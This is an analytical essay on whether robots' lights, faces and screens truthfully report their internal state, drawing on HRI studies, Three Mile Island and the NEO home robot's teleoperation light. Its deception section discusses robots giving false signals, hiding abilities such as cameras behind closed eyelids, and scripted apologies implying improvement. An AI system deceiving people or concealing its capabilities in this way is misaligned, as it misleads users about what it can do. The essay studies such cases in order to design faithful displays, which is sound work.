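### Displays on a car

Pedestrians have similar trouble with automated vehicles. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024) describes a test of a vehicle that projected coloured signals. Participants couldn't always tell whether a colour was an instruction to them or a sign of what the vehicle would do. One thought the projections were the car's normal lighting. Two said they understood the red only after seeing the whole sequence of red, yellow and green.

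Participants in such a test know there is something to look at, but Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, studied pedestrians who did not know they were in an experiment. They drove an electric car around a university campus in Nottingham with the driver hidden in a car-seat costume. A second researcher sat in the back like a passenger and switched the external display by hand. The team analysed video of 520 pedestrians at four crossing points and received 64 survey responses.

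The car used one of three displays, or none. One was an animated face with the words "I'm giving way". Another showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". The most abstract was a strip of light above the windscreen. A bright spot moved from side to side along it like an eye and blinked when the car was giving way.

Of the 18 survey respondents who rated the abstract strip, 15 found it unclear. The displays with words did much better, with 14 of 23 people rating the car picture positively for clarity and 15 of 23 rating the face positively. But people were rating how clear the message seemed to them, and someone can find a message clear and still misunderstand it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of words from the effect of position, because the words were on the bonnet while the abstract strip was higher up, where fewer people may have seen it.

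Many pedestrians never interpreted the display. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 noticed it before deciding to go, and only 10 said it influenced them. The share who notice it may be even lower among pedestrians in general, because the researchers particularly approached people who had shown an interest in the car. When respondents named the information that mattered most to their decision, about 80% of the answers concerned the car's speed, distance or position on the road.

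Laboratory legibility scores don't measure whether people notice a display in time, because everybody in the laboratory is looking at the robot. If 40% of people notice a display in time and 60% of those understand it, the display informs only 24% of people.

Almost everyone crossed in front of the car, whichever display it had and even when it had none. We can't learn much about the displays from this, because three of the four crossing points were marked pedestrian crossings and the car gave way every time. The researcher in the back seat also switched the display to "giving way" as the driver began to brake, so pedestrians could have told that the car was giving way just by watching its wheels.

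None of these experiments tested whether the robot's signals were true, and people who have learned to read a signal will also act on a false one. Fernandez and colleagues programmed their robot to move into the lane it had signalled, and after one demonstration eight out of ten people got out of its way. If it had then signalled left and moved right, most of them would probably have stepped into its path.

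## What do a robot's facial expressions stand for?

Anyone can check a robot's turn signal by watching which way the robot goes, but you can't check a smile that way. To know what a smile stands for, you have to know what triggers it. If a delivery robot smiles at a visitor in a hospital corridor, the smile might mean that the robot has found the right ward, that its software rates the encounter as pleasant, or only that a programmer thought visitors would like a smile at that point.

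### Kismet: one set of values for face and behaviour

Kismet was a robot head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes its software in enough detail to trace a single expression from start to finish. Where she puts "emotion" in quotation marks, she means an analogy with emotions in animals or humans. Suppose somebody shakes a toy right in front of Kismet's eyes.

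1. The cameras pick up the toy's colour, size, motion and distance. A hand-written rule classes it as a threat because it is too close and too fast. If it moved gently, other rules would class it as wanted or unwanted, depending on whether Kismet was currently seeking toys or people.
2. The software tags the threat with three numbers between −1250 and 1250. Arousal (how stimulating it is) gets 1200, valence (how pleasant it is) gets −1000, and stance (whether to approach or withdraw) gets −1000.
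3. Separate processes for fear, anger, joy and so on check whether these numbers fall within their own range. Here only fear matches on all three. Its activation is $A = E + B + P - \delta_t$, where $E$ measures how well the numbers fit, $B$ is a constant that makes the emotion easier to trigger, $P$ keeps an active emotion going so that the robot doesn't flicker between states, and $\delta_t$ makes it fade within seconds.
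4. The process with the highest activation wins. It sends the three numbers to the face and also activates a matching behaviour, in this case fleeing.
5. The face blends nine stored postures according to the numbers. For arousal, the contribution is $\alpha P_{\text{high}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{low}}$, where $P_{\text{high}}$ is a wide-eyed posture and $P_{\text{low}}$ a tired one. If $\alpha$ rises in a straight line across the range, an arousal of 1200 gives $\alpha = 0.98$, so the face is almost entirely wide-eyed.
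6. If the toy keeps coming and the activation passes a second, higher threshold, Kismet shuts its eyes and turns its head away.

So Kismet's fearful face indicates that the process that can make the robot turn away is active. A fault in an earlier version shows how closely the face and behaviour depended on the same numbers. That version averaged all the incoming tags, so when Kismet was tired, the low arousal from fatigue cancelled out the high arousal from a threatening toy. The result was too weak to trigger either fear or escape, even though the robot should have protected itself.

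Kismet's facial expression doesn't guarantee that the matching behaviour will follow. Breazeal set the threshold for expression below the threshold for action so that a person would see the fear first and have time to stop what they were doing. If the person stops, Kismet will have looked frightened without fleeing. The face also shows only the strongest process, so a viewer can't tell whether another was nearly as strong.

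People can misread a robot's expression even when it reflects the robot's real state. Breazeal showed 17 people, most of them 12-year-olds, photographs of seven of Kismet's expressions and asked them to choose a label for each from a list of ten. They recognised sorrow best (83%) and fear worst (47%). Three of the 17 mistook fear for joy, a mistake that would lead someone holding the toy to keep shaking it. They probably did so because the lip mechanism made the ends of Kismet's lips curl up slightly.

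### Faces on a script

A much simpler method is to store a few faces and decide in advance which event triggers each one. Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, did this with Baxter, a large industrial robot that packed groceries for 64 people, one at a time. Half of the people saw a face on the robot's screen, and the other half saw a dark screen. The face was happy while the packing went well, turned angry when the robot threw a foam potato past the person or swung a cereal box close to them, and went from surprised to sad when its gripper kept missing a box.

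Baxter had no value that stood for anger. The researchers had programmed the angry face to appear with the throw, so the face indicated at most which part of the program was running. The sad face is easier to defend because it coincided with a failed grip. Anyone who took it to mean "this isn't working" was right, even though the researchers had staged the failure.

The researchers also used the missed box to test whether people would help by putting the box in or under the gripper. When this was the first failure they saw, 26 of 32 people helped (81%), compared with 19 of 32 (59%) when the robot had already damaged some groceries and thrown or waved something at them. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. The researchers' one-sided test gave a probability of just under 5% for a drop this large by chance, and a two-sided test would double that.

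The face had no clear effect on whether people helped. Of the 32 people who saw it, 24 helped with the missed box, compared with 21 of the 32 who saw a dark screen, and a difference that small could easily be chance. But in the questionnaire, all 32 people who saw the face reported helping, compared with 25 of the 32 who saw the dark screen. Morales and colleagues think some were counting help they gave at other moments.

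The expressions did change how at least some participants interpreted a failure. One thought the robot had dropped the cereal box by accident, "since the robot looked sad", but doubted that a later failure was an accident because the robot looked angry. The researchers had planned both failures. About half the participants (31 of 64) didn't believe the failures were accidental, many because they suspected that the failures were part of the experiment, so the robot's face was only one influence on their opinion.

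A sad face may also help a robot regain trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on a building site. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task, and in the other it counted bricks in a store and reported the number. It first succeeded and showed a glad face. It then failed, and afterwards showed a sad face while it apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event.

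| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and glad face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

The students' average trust was 65.3 before they worked with the robot. In the first task, the apology brought trust back to about that level and recovered 44% of the loss. In the second task, it recovered 38%.

It is hard to say how much of this recovery was due to the sad face, because it always appeared with the spoken apology. No group experienced a failure without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the initial annoyance passed.

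The ratings also recovered unevenly. In the first task, warmth scores, which included friendliness and communication, returned to the high 70s, while competence scores rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This is reasonable, because the robot had been polite but hadn't yet shown that it could now do the job. It's less clear why the competence scores rose at all.

People can also trust a face more without understanding it better. In *See What I Mean?*, Ebisu, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 37 people in a university atrium to steer Cozmo, a small robot with a screen for a face, through two mazes. The person couldn't see the walls and the robot couldn't see the fire hazards, so they needed to share what they knew. After each move, the screen suggested the next one with either cartoon eyes or icons resembling street signs. The displays were animated for one group and still for the other.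 Afterwards, participants wrote down what each display had meant, and graders scored their answers from 0 to 2.

| Display | Average score for interpretation | Mazes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Still icons | 1.40 | 56% |
| Animated icons | 1.32 | 50% |
| Animated eyes | 0.89 | 68% |
| Still eyes | 0.84 | 71% |

The group with animated displays rated their trust in the robot at 7.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.1 in the other group. But animation made little difference to how well people interpreted the displays, whereas they understood icons clearly better than eyes. People's sense of how well they had understood the robot didn't reliably match their interpretation scores.

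The maze results are weaker evidence. Ebisu and colleagues report that still eyes had the highest success rate, but 37 people did two mazes each, which makes only 74 runs. The percentages fit 12 successes in 17 runs for still eyes and 13 in 19 for animated ones, so one more failure with still eyes would have reversed the order. A designer who asked people which robot they trusted would choose the animated display without finding out whether anyone could read it.

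### Faces from a language model

Scripted expressions soon become repetitive, and nobody can script every moment of a conversation, so some newer systems use a large language model to choose the robot's expression. *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) describes a robot that asks people about their day and reacts while they talk. The software transcribes their speech and sends it to a language model five words at a time. The model picks an emotion and an intensity, such as "concern, low", or leaves the face as it is. When the person stops talking, a second model writes the robot's reply and picks an expression to go with it. That expression stays on the screen for three seconds before the face returns to neutral.

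Fifteen people tried the system, and on average they judged the face appropriate 75% of the time. Their main complaint was about the intensity of the expressions. One participant found that the robot showed far too much emotion over the question of what they had eaten. Another felt reassured that the robot was "actually listening".

The 75% measures how well the face suited the conversation, not how well it matched a state of the robot. The prompt told both models to act as an "empathetic and supportive social robot", so the instructions set the robot's attitude before anyone spoke. A concerned face indicates that the model selected concern as a fitting reaction. That selection is a real event in the software, but it controls little apart from the face.

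*Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the robot's expression from inside the language model instead of prompting the model to name one. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it uses to score every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

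To read valence from the hidden state, the researchers took 50 strongly positive words and 50 strongly negative ones from a published list. For each word, the model already stores a vector that it multiplies with the hidden state to get that word's score. The researchers averaged the vectors for each group, subtracted the negative average from the positive one, and multiplied the hidden state by the result. It follows that, apart from some rescaling,

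$$\text{valence} = \text{average score of the positive words} - \text{average score of the negative words}$$

If the model currently favours words like "wonderful" over words like "terrible", the face moves towards a smile. The system computes arousal in the same way from another set of words. It then blends seven stored expressions, including a neutral one, and sends the result to the 29 motors of a silicone-skinned face. This takes less than a thousandth of a second per token, not counting the time to run the language model, so the face can change mid-sentence.

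This value is more than a count of cheerful words, because the model's representation of a remark evidently depended on the situation around it. The researchers built 200 test cases in which the same positive remark followed either good news or bad news. After bad news, the remark was sarcastic, and its valence was 0.19 lower on average on a scale from −1 to 1.

In one of the headline results, a camera recorded the face moving in the matching direction 87.5% of the time when the valence signal changed markedly within a reply. This shows that the motors followed the signal, but it doesn't test whether the signal is a good measure of emotion. Rival systems did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because Liu and colleagues scored them against their own system's signal. In a separate test, 20 people watched silent videos and chose the face that best matched sentences with a change of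 mood. They picked the new system's face in 83.5% of trials, over a fixed expression and a version with the movements in random order.

Here the face does reflect an internal state that affects what the robot does next, since the same hidden state determines the next word. But it shows only the emotional tone of the text. If the robot read a sad story aloud, its face would presumably fall at the sad parts, and a listener would be mistaken to conclude that something was wrong with the robot.

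### Do such faces deceive people?

Danaher argues in *Robot Betrayal* (2020) that people use the word "deception" for three different things that robots do. A robot can give a false signal about the outside world, such as a "way clear" light in front of a blocked door. It can show signs of an inner state or ability that it lacks. Or it can conceal an ability it has, as when its eyes look away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording them.

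The usual objection to expressive faces is that they give false signs of an inner state. Sherry Turkle, whom Danaher discusses, objects to robots that cry, laugh or show concern because they suggest a mutual relationship where there is none, and she writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Danaher thinks this usually isn't really deception. He argues, roughly, that we judge other people's inner states by how they behave and should judge robots by the same standard, a view he calls ethical behaviourism. He speaks of betrayal only when a robot conceals its abilities.

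Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Some philosophers hold that deception requires an intention to create a false belief. On their view, Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, deceives them only if someone means them to take it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey focus instead on the person who ends up with the false belief, and they consider the deception wrong when it harms individuals or society. For example, a robot's appearance may lead people to overestimate its abilities or think it is sentient, and so to trust it when they shouldn't.

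One reply is that users know the robot is a machine. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such technologies with stage magic, and audiences don't usually complain that the magician lied to them. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher also summarises, go further and argue that people react to emotional cues immediately, without first forming a belief about what the robot feels, so the reaction doesn't require a false belief.

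That may well be true, but if the reaction doesn't depend on a false belief, knowing the truth won't prevent it. In one of Breazeal's studies, five women spoke to Kismet in different tones of voice. When they scolded it, its head sank and its face grew sad, and several of them said they felt "terrible" or "guilty", though they almost certainly knew they were talking to a robot. The students whose trust rose after the four-legged robot's apology probably didn't think it was sorry either. If people know that a robot is a machine, its expressions aren't lies, but they still influence people, and that influence causes the harm that Sharkey and Sharkey worry about.

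A second reply is that an expression can accurately show a functional state, meaning a state defined by what it does in the robot, whether or not the robot feels anything. The strength of this reply depends on the robot's design.

Treating a facial expression as a prediction of behavior works best for Kismet. A person who sees the fearful face and thinks "it will turn away if I go on" has understood the robot correctly, even if it feels nothing. But its designers, Breazeal and Scassellati, write in *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* that for a robot to interact socially, the human "must believe that the robot has beliefs, desires, and intentions". Kismet's sorrowful face was also meant to get people to pay attention to it. The three numbers behind Kismet's expressions justify a prediction about what it will do, but not guilt about having hurt it. A face can therefore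 accurately show the robot's state and still push people into reactions that nothing in the robot warrants.

The reply is much weaker for the robot that apologised. Someone who looks sad, apologises and asks for another chance implies that they will try to do better, but nothing in the robot's software had changed, and the script made it fail the next task too. The apology therefore suggested something false about the robot's future performance. This is arguably a bigger problem than its lack of sorrow, because it matters to a person deciding whether to rely on the robot.

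A designer could make a robot's sad face stand for something real, without giving the robot feelings, by showing it only when the software has detected a failure and changed something as a result, for example by recalibrating the gripper. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people's expectations of a robot should be consistent with the abilities it has demonstrated.

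The user who felt that the *Xpress* robot was "actually listening" was right in a limited sense, because the software had transcribed the words and a language model had processed them. If the user meant that the robot cared, the face was no evidence of that, because the prompt called for a supportive face regardless. Training a model on users' approval could make this problem worse. People can notice when a confidence display that shows "80% sure" is wrong too often, but it is hard to see what would expose an unfounded look of concern.

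The face built by Liu and colleagues can more plausibly be said to report something, as long as people take it as a sign of where the sentence is heading. The researchers point out that showing an internal state immediately can be socially inappropriate, and they plan an optional stage between the signal and the motors that could soften, delay or switch off the expression. If they add it, a viewer couldn't tell whether a calm face meant that the signal was neutral or that the software was holding the expression back.

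Holding back an expression also brings the design closer to concealment, which Danaher considers the most serious kind of deception. People seem to distinguish between kinds of deception too. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study that presented 498 people with robots in medical, cleaning and retail work. The robots deceived in each of Danaher's three ways, and the study found that people's acceptance depended on the lie.

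None of the three ways of producing an expression rules out concealment, because a face can be accurate about one thing while distracting from another. Kismet had a camera behind each pupil and two more between its eyes. When it shut its eyes to escape from a toy, a person would naturally assume it could no longer see, but its eyelids didn't cover the second pair of cameras.

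## Does the display match what the robot is doing?

When engineers write the rule for a robot's light by hand, they can test the light's accuracy by comparing it with the value that drives it. But lights with very simple rules have misled people, including trained operators with strong reason to look carefully. The best-known case comes from a nuclear power plant.

### A lamp that shows the command

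On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The valve opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed the valve as closed.

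The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

The operators believed the light and missed other signs of a leak. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators thought the pressurizer was filling up completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. This left much of the reactor core without water and severely damaged it. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

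The plant had added the light about a year earlier, after the same valve had stuck open, but the light couldn't reveal that failure. The temperature of the pipe behind the relief valve provided other evidence. The plant's procedures called for closing a backup valve if the pipe got hotter than 130°F. But the pipe had been well above that for weeks with the backup valve still open, so operators probably no longer saw a hot pipe as a warning.

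A robot's status light can show that the software sent a command without showing whether the robot carried it out. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines in a drawer, and its software turns a light green when it sends a "lock" command to the bolt. If a box jams the bolt, the light still turns green. The nurses may have seen the green light be right for months, but only on days when the bolt worked, so they can't tell from experience what the light will do when the bolt fails.

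This green light shows that the software sent the lock command, so the label "lock command sent" is accurate, but the label "locked" describes the state of the bolt, which the software never checked. An engineer can find lights with this problem without running the robot by checking whether each light's value comes from a command or a sensor.

### Wrong estimates and late signals

A lamp that depends on a sensor can be wrong when the sensor is wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a case at the San Onofre plant in California. After somebody changed the limit switch settings on certain valves, the control room showed them as closed when they were partly open, and the reactor's cooling system cooled down too fast.

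A robot's estimates usually involve more guesswork than the reading from a switch on a valve. For example, vision software can mistake a reflection in a puddle for a hole. A tester needs both a log of the robot's estimates and a video of the light to distinguish such an error from a display fault.

A display can also show a state that has already passed. At Three Mile Island, the printer that recorded alarms fell more than two hours behind events. Robot displays have much shorter delays, such as the second and a half that CoBot's light strip may take to pick up a new animation, but a robot's state also changes much faster than a nuclear plant's.

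The effect of a delay is easy to estimate. If a state lasts $T$ seconds on average and the light lags by $d$ seconds, where $d$ is smaller than $T$, the light is wrong for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{d}{T}$$

If a status light lags half a second behind the robot, it is wrong 5% of the time when each state lasts ten seconds, and 50% of the time when each lasts one second. These errors all occur just after the robot changes state, when somebody nearby is most likely to be deciding what to do.

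A delay in the light is more dangerous when the robot starts moving than when it stops. A pedestrian could be hit if the light still shows "stopped" after the robot has set off, but will only wait an extra half a second if it shows "moving" for that long after the robot has stopped. An engineer who can't remove the delay can at least have the robot change the light to "moving" and then wait half a second before it moves.

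### Lamps that software can switch separately

Researchers have run a laptop's camera while its indicator light stayed off. The same thing can happen on a robot if its software switches a device with one command and the device's lamp with another. A programming error or a crash between the two commands can leave the lamp showing the wrong state, and an intruder could cause the same mismatch on purpose. A display has decoupled when it varies independently of the state or action it is supposed to report.

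Separate control is convenient for research. It let the experimenter in the study by Schreiter and colleagues trigger an error light on a robot that had no error. Some robot lights were never linked to the robot's state. Baraka and Veloso mention a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose lights expressed the emotions of the people in a café-style room. A visitor who took the lights for the robot's own status would have misread them.

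### Lights that show a remote operator

Separate switching is a particular problem for a light meant to warn people that somebody is watching them. 1X's home robot NEO has such a light in the rings around its ears, and people will probably need it often. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, reports that NEO is on sale but works under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, also wrote that operators would steer the robot at first.

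1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, with operator sessions that owners can schedule for chores the robot doesn't know. If an operator is nearly always present, the light will be less useful, because people will soon stop noticing a light that is nearly always on.

It is also unclear exactly what the light shows. 1X's own description of the ear rings doesn't mention remote operators. Press accounts do, but they describe three different rules:

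- According to BGR, the ears turn blue when an operator has permission to take over.
- AI News reports that the rings change colour during a remote session.
- Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* attributes to 1X the statement that the rings light up when remote control is active.

These may be loose descriptions of a single rule. Taken literally, though, they would produce different signals in the same situation:

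| Situation | Light shows permission | Light shows a session | Light shows active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner has approved a session, but nobody has connected | On | Off | Off |
| Operator is watching while NEO works by itself | On | On | Off |
| Operator is steering NEO | On | On | On |

The middle row matters most for privacy. A light that showed only active control would stay off while a stranger looked around the kitchen through the robot's cameras. This may well be common, because 1X describes its operators as people who can "remotely supervise" the robot.

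Owners can also monitor NEO through an app and steer it from anywhere with a virtual-reality device. A guest or cleaner might want to know when an owner is doing this as much as when a 1X operator is, but it is unclear from the descriptions whether the ears change colour when an owner is watching or steering.

Owners have other protections. They must consent each time an operator connects and can end the session at any time, according to AI News. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the robot may also be able to blur people in the operator's view. But a guest without the app cannot give consent or end a session, and has to rely on the light.

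A broken lamp is more dangerous if the rings light up only when an operator is connected, because people may take the dark rings to mean that nobody is watching. If the rings show one colour for autonomous work and another for remote sessions, a dead lamp matches neither, and somebody may notice that it needs repair.

Only a test can establish whether the light does what it is supposed to do. A tester could start and end sessions at known times, film the ears, and record when video leaves the robot over the home network. Even if the video is encrypted, the amount of data would usually show when the robot is sending it. The tester should also interrupt the connection halfway through a session, because the software may treat the session as over before the video has stopped.

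### How to measure faithfulness

Suppose a tester runs a robot 1,000 times and checks its log after each run. The software registered a fault in 20 runs. The red light came on in 15 of those runs and in 10 of the 980 runs without a registered fault.

| | Red light | No red light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No fault | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

The light matched the log in 985 of 1,000 runs, or 98.5%. This is less impressive than it looks, because faults are so rare that a robot with no red light would still match the log in 98% of runs.

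Two other figures are more informative. The light showed 15 of the 20 faults, a sensitivity of 75%, which matters to a maintenance manager who relies on it to find broken robots. It turned red 25 times, and 15 of those were real faults, so a red light meant a fault only 60% of the time. A nurse deciding whether to phone the manager about a red light needs this second figure.

The second figure also depends on how common faults are. If the same light were installed on a better-built robot with only 2 faults in 1,000 runs, then at the same rates it would correctly turn red about 1.5 times and falsely about 10 times, so only 13% of red lights would indicate a fault. On a badly built robot with 200 faults in 1,000 runs, the figure would be 95%. Because the figure can vary this much for the same light, a manufacturer that reports only this figure should also report how often faults occurred.

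The test included 1,000 runs, but its sensitivity estimate is based on only 20 faults. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 51% to 91%, so the light might miss about half of all faults or fewer than one in ten. If the tester deliberately caused 200 faults and the light showed 150 of them, the interval would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

So far the comparison has been between the light and the software's own record. Comparing that record with an engineer's inspection of the machine would show whether the robot needs better sensors as well as a better display.

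Counting runs also hides delays. If a fault lasts a minute and the light turns red only for the last ten seconds, the run counts as a success. For a light that shows movement or a remote session, it is better to count the seconds when the light doesn't match the robot's state, and to report the longest delay as well as the average.

### Why the tester has to change the state

A display can be right every time in ordinary use without showing what the machine is actually doing. The lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve, would have been right whenever the valve obeyed. A lamp connected to the valve itself would have been right in all those cases too. To tell the two lamps apart, a tester would have to send the command to close while something held the valve open.

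Robots have many values that usually change together. A delivery robot that meets an obstacle also stops, so a "blocked" light could actually be following the robot's speed. Watching deliveries all day might never reveal this. A tester can find out by changing one thing at a time:

| What the tester does during a delivery | Light that follows "path blocked" | Light that follows "speed is zero" |
|---|---|---|
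| Puts a cart across the path | On | On |
| Takes the cart away | Off | Off |
| Pauses the robot with the path clear | Off | On |
| Unplugs a wheel motor with the path clear | Off | On |

Most people would think of the first two tests, and both lights pass them. Only the last two tests show that the second light is wrong. Another useful test is to try switching the light off in software while the cart is still there. If that works, the light can stop matching the state, even if it never has so far.

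Such checks are routine in the nuclear industry. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the industry's code requires someone to go to each valve that has a remote indicator and check the indicator's accuracy at least once every two years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires plants to check valve position lights against something else, such as a flow meter, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

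The rule's exceptions help explain why looking at the valve isn't always enough. Plants may use a different method for valves that are "not susceptible to stem-disk separation". In other valves, the disk that blocks the flow can come off the stem that moves it. Someone watching from outside would then see both the stem and the light indicate "closed" while water kept flowing through the pipe. A flow meter would show the problem because it measures the flow itself.

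A hospital could do something similar with its delivery robots at little cost. Every few months, a technician could block a robot's path, pause it, jam its drawer and disconnect a sensor, and note what the lights did each time. The technician should also repeat the check after software updates, since an update can break a lamp that has worked for years.

### Studies with scripted displays

Experiments on robots rarely provide this kind of evidence, because the researchers often decide in advance what the display will show. Heron and Lau (2026) write in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that much of the research on trust in robots has relied on scripted behaviour, simulations or hidden operators. They don't count the studies, so it is hard to say how large the share is.

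Studies that use scripted displays are easy to find. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a virtual-reality experiment, showed invented confidence percentages on a simulated car. In the outdoor studies by Yu and colleagues and by Large and colleagues, a person operated the display. A scripted signal avoids the problems of a real one because it arrives on time and in the situation the researchers intended.

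Heron and Lau point out that delays and misunderstood speech are normal in robots on the market. In their own pilot study, a small robot called Misty II helped people solve puzzles without a human operator. The researcher left the room, and software handled the robot's conversation, face and lights. In one version, the robot also estimated how people felt and commented on it, for example by telling them it could see they were frustrated.

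That remark is a kind of status display, because it reports the robot's internal estimate. The study was about trust and collaboration, and was not designed to measure how often such remarks matched the estimate, or how often the estimate matched the person. But it shows that researchers can run an experiment without a hidden operator. When a robot produces its own signals, researchers can log its internal values and compare the two, so a trust study could also report how often the display was right.

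### Sensing the effect

The most direct way to fix a lamp that shows a command is to connect it to a sensor that detects the result. After Three Mile Island, the NRC called for reactors to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room. The NRC's *References and Guidance* lists this requirement as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

One way to do this is to listen to the pipe. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors that attach to the outside of a valve or the pipe near it. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a closed one. These sensors don't depend on the command or on the switch that stops the motor.

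The more directly a sensor measures what people care about, the fewer failures can make a robot's display wrong. A switch that the bolt presses only when it has slid all the way in could control the drawer light. To show movement, a designer could use a sensor that counts wheel turns instead of relying on the command to the motors. This is better but not perfect, because wheels can spin on a wet floor while the robot stays where it is.

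A sensor can still fail in the same way as the machine it checks. NRC (2013) describes a design flaw at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where several valves could stop partly open while their lights showed them as fully closed. The failure needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. An accident triggers a signal to close a valve, and its motor starts.
2. When the valve is still between 5% and 15% open, depending on its setting, a limit switch changes position. Its purpose is to prevent the motor from restarting again and again once the valve has closed. The "closed" light depends on the same moving part, so the light changes too.
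3. Normally the motor keeps running, and the valve closes fully soon afterwards. But the plant's response to an accident includes briefly cutting power to some equipment, and the cut may come at exactly this moment.
4. When the power returns, the limit switch stops the motor from restarting. The valve stays up to 15% open, and the light shows "closed".

With steady power, the valve closes and the light is correct, so an ordinary test would not have found the flaw. The plant's owner discovered it while studying how the plant's voltage would behave during an accident. The NRC judged that the flaw had very low safety significance at Limerick, but warned that it could matter more elsewhere.

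Robot designers may be tempted to make the same mistake because sharing a sensor saves money. If one switch both stops the motor that drives a drawer's bolt and turns on the "locked" light, a badly placed switch will stop the bolt too early and still turn on the light. If the light had its own correctly placed switch, it would stay off, which would at least show that something is wrong.

### Wiring the lamp to the device

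A designer can prevent software from switching a camera's indicator lamp separately from the camera by connecting the lamp to the camera's own power line, so that any current that starts the camera also lights the lamp. An intruder who controlled every program on the robot still couldn't turn off the light without turning off the camera.

The lamp can still burn out, and if it is wired in parallel with the camera, the camera will keep working without it. The camera can also take a picture in a fiftieth of a second, and few people would notice the lamp flash that briefly. A small circuit that keeps the lamp on for a few seconds after the camera stops would solve this. However the lamp is wired, someone can still cover it. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag accidentally covered an indicator light for the emergency water supply.

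The home robot NEO uses its cameras to find its way around, so a lamp on the cameras' power line would be on whenever the robot was working and couldn't show whether anyone was watching. Connecting the lamp to the radio wouldn't help much either if the robot also used the radio for messages from the owner's app.

A designer would have to give remote viewing its own hardware. For example, the video for operators could pass through a chip used only for that, with the lamp on the chip's power line. This works only if the video has no other way out. If the main computer can also send pictures over the ordinary connection, someone could watch through that connection while the lamp is off.

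### Blocking the action unless the lamp is lit

An interlock makes the device's operation depend on the lamp. A sensor checks that current is flowing through the lamp or, better, that it is giving off light, and a switch powers the device only if it is. If the lamp burns out, the device stops. On a robot with a remote operator, a dead lamp would cut off the operator's video.

This guarantees that the action never happens without the light, but the light can still come on without the action. That is acceptable for a privacy light, because a false warning is only a nuisance, while a missing one means someone's privacy is violated. But a green light that means "safe to pass" is dangerous if it comes on when the brakes are off, so its circuit has to allow the light only while a sensor confirms that they are on.

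Interlocks also turn small failures into larger ones, because a failed lamp stops the robot. If each lamp fails on average once every two years, a hospital with 100 robots will have about 50 stoppages a year. A second lamp reduces the problem, but staff who are tired of stopped robots may still bypass the sensor, which removes the guarantee.

Some actions should never depend on a working status light. A robot must still brake if its brake light is broken, and a remote operator may need to move a robot that is blocking a fire exit. The designer has to accept that these actions will sometimes happen without the light, and perhaps add a sound as a backup.

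Wiring and interlocks both need hardware that runs only when the reported state is true. Cameras and brakes have power lines, but no wire carries current only when a robot is about to turn left or is 80% sure of what it sees. Those states exist only as values in software, so their displays depend on code that reads the right value. In a neural-network controller, there may be no single value to read.

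## Can the state of a learned controller be read and displayed?

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned controller that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. At every step, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. Unlike the variables in CoBot's software, these numbers have no labels such as "blocked" or "unsure".

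Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. OpenVLA, a research model, divides each movement into seven parts: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. For each part, it assigns a probability to every possible value, and the robot executes the most likely one. Other VLAs output a short sequence of movements, such as the next ten steps, before they process new camera images.

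A warning light would be useful on such a robot. According to *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, VLAs succeed up to 80–90% of the time on tasks they trained on, but only 30–60% on new ones. Engineers have tried to get a warning signal from the spread of the model's outputs, its internal numbers, the text it generates before moving, and its own confidence.

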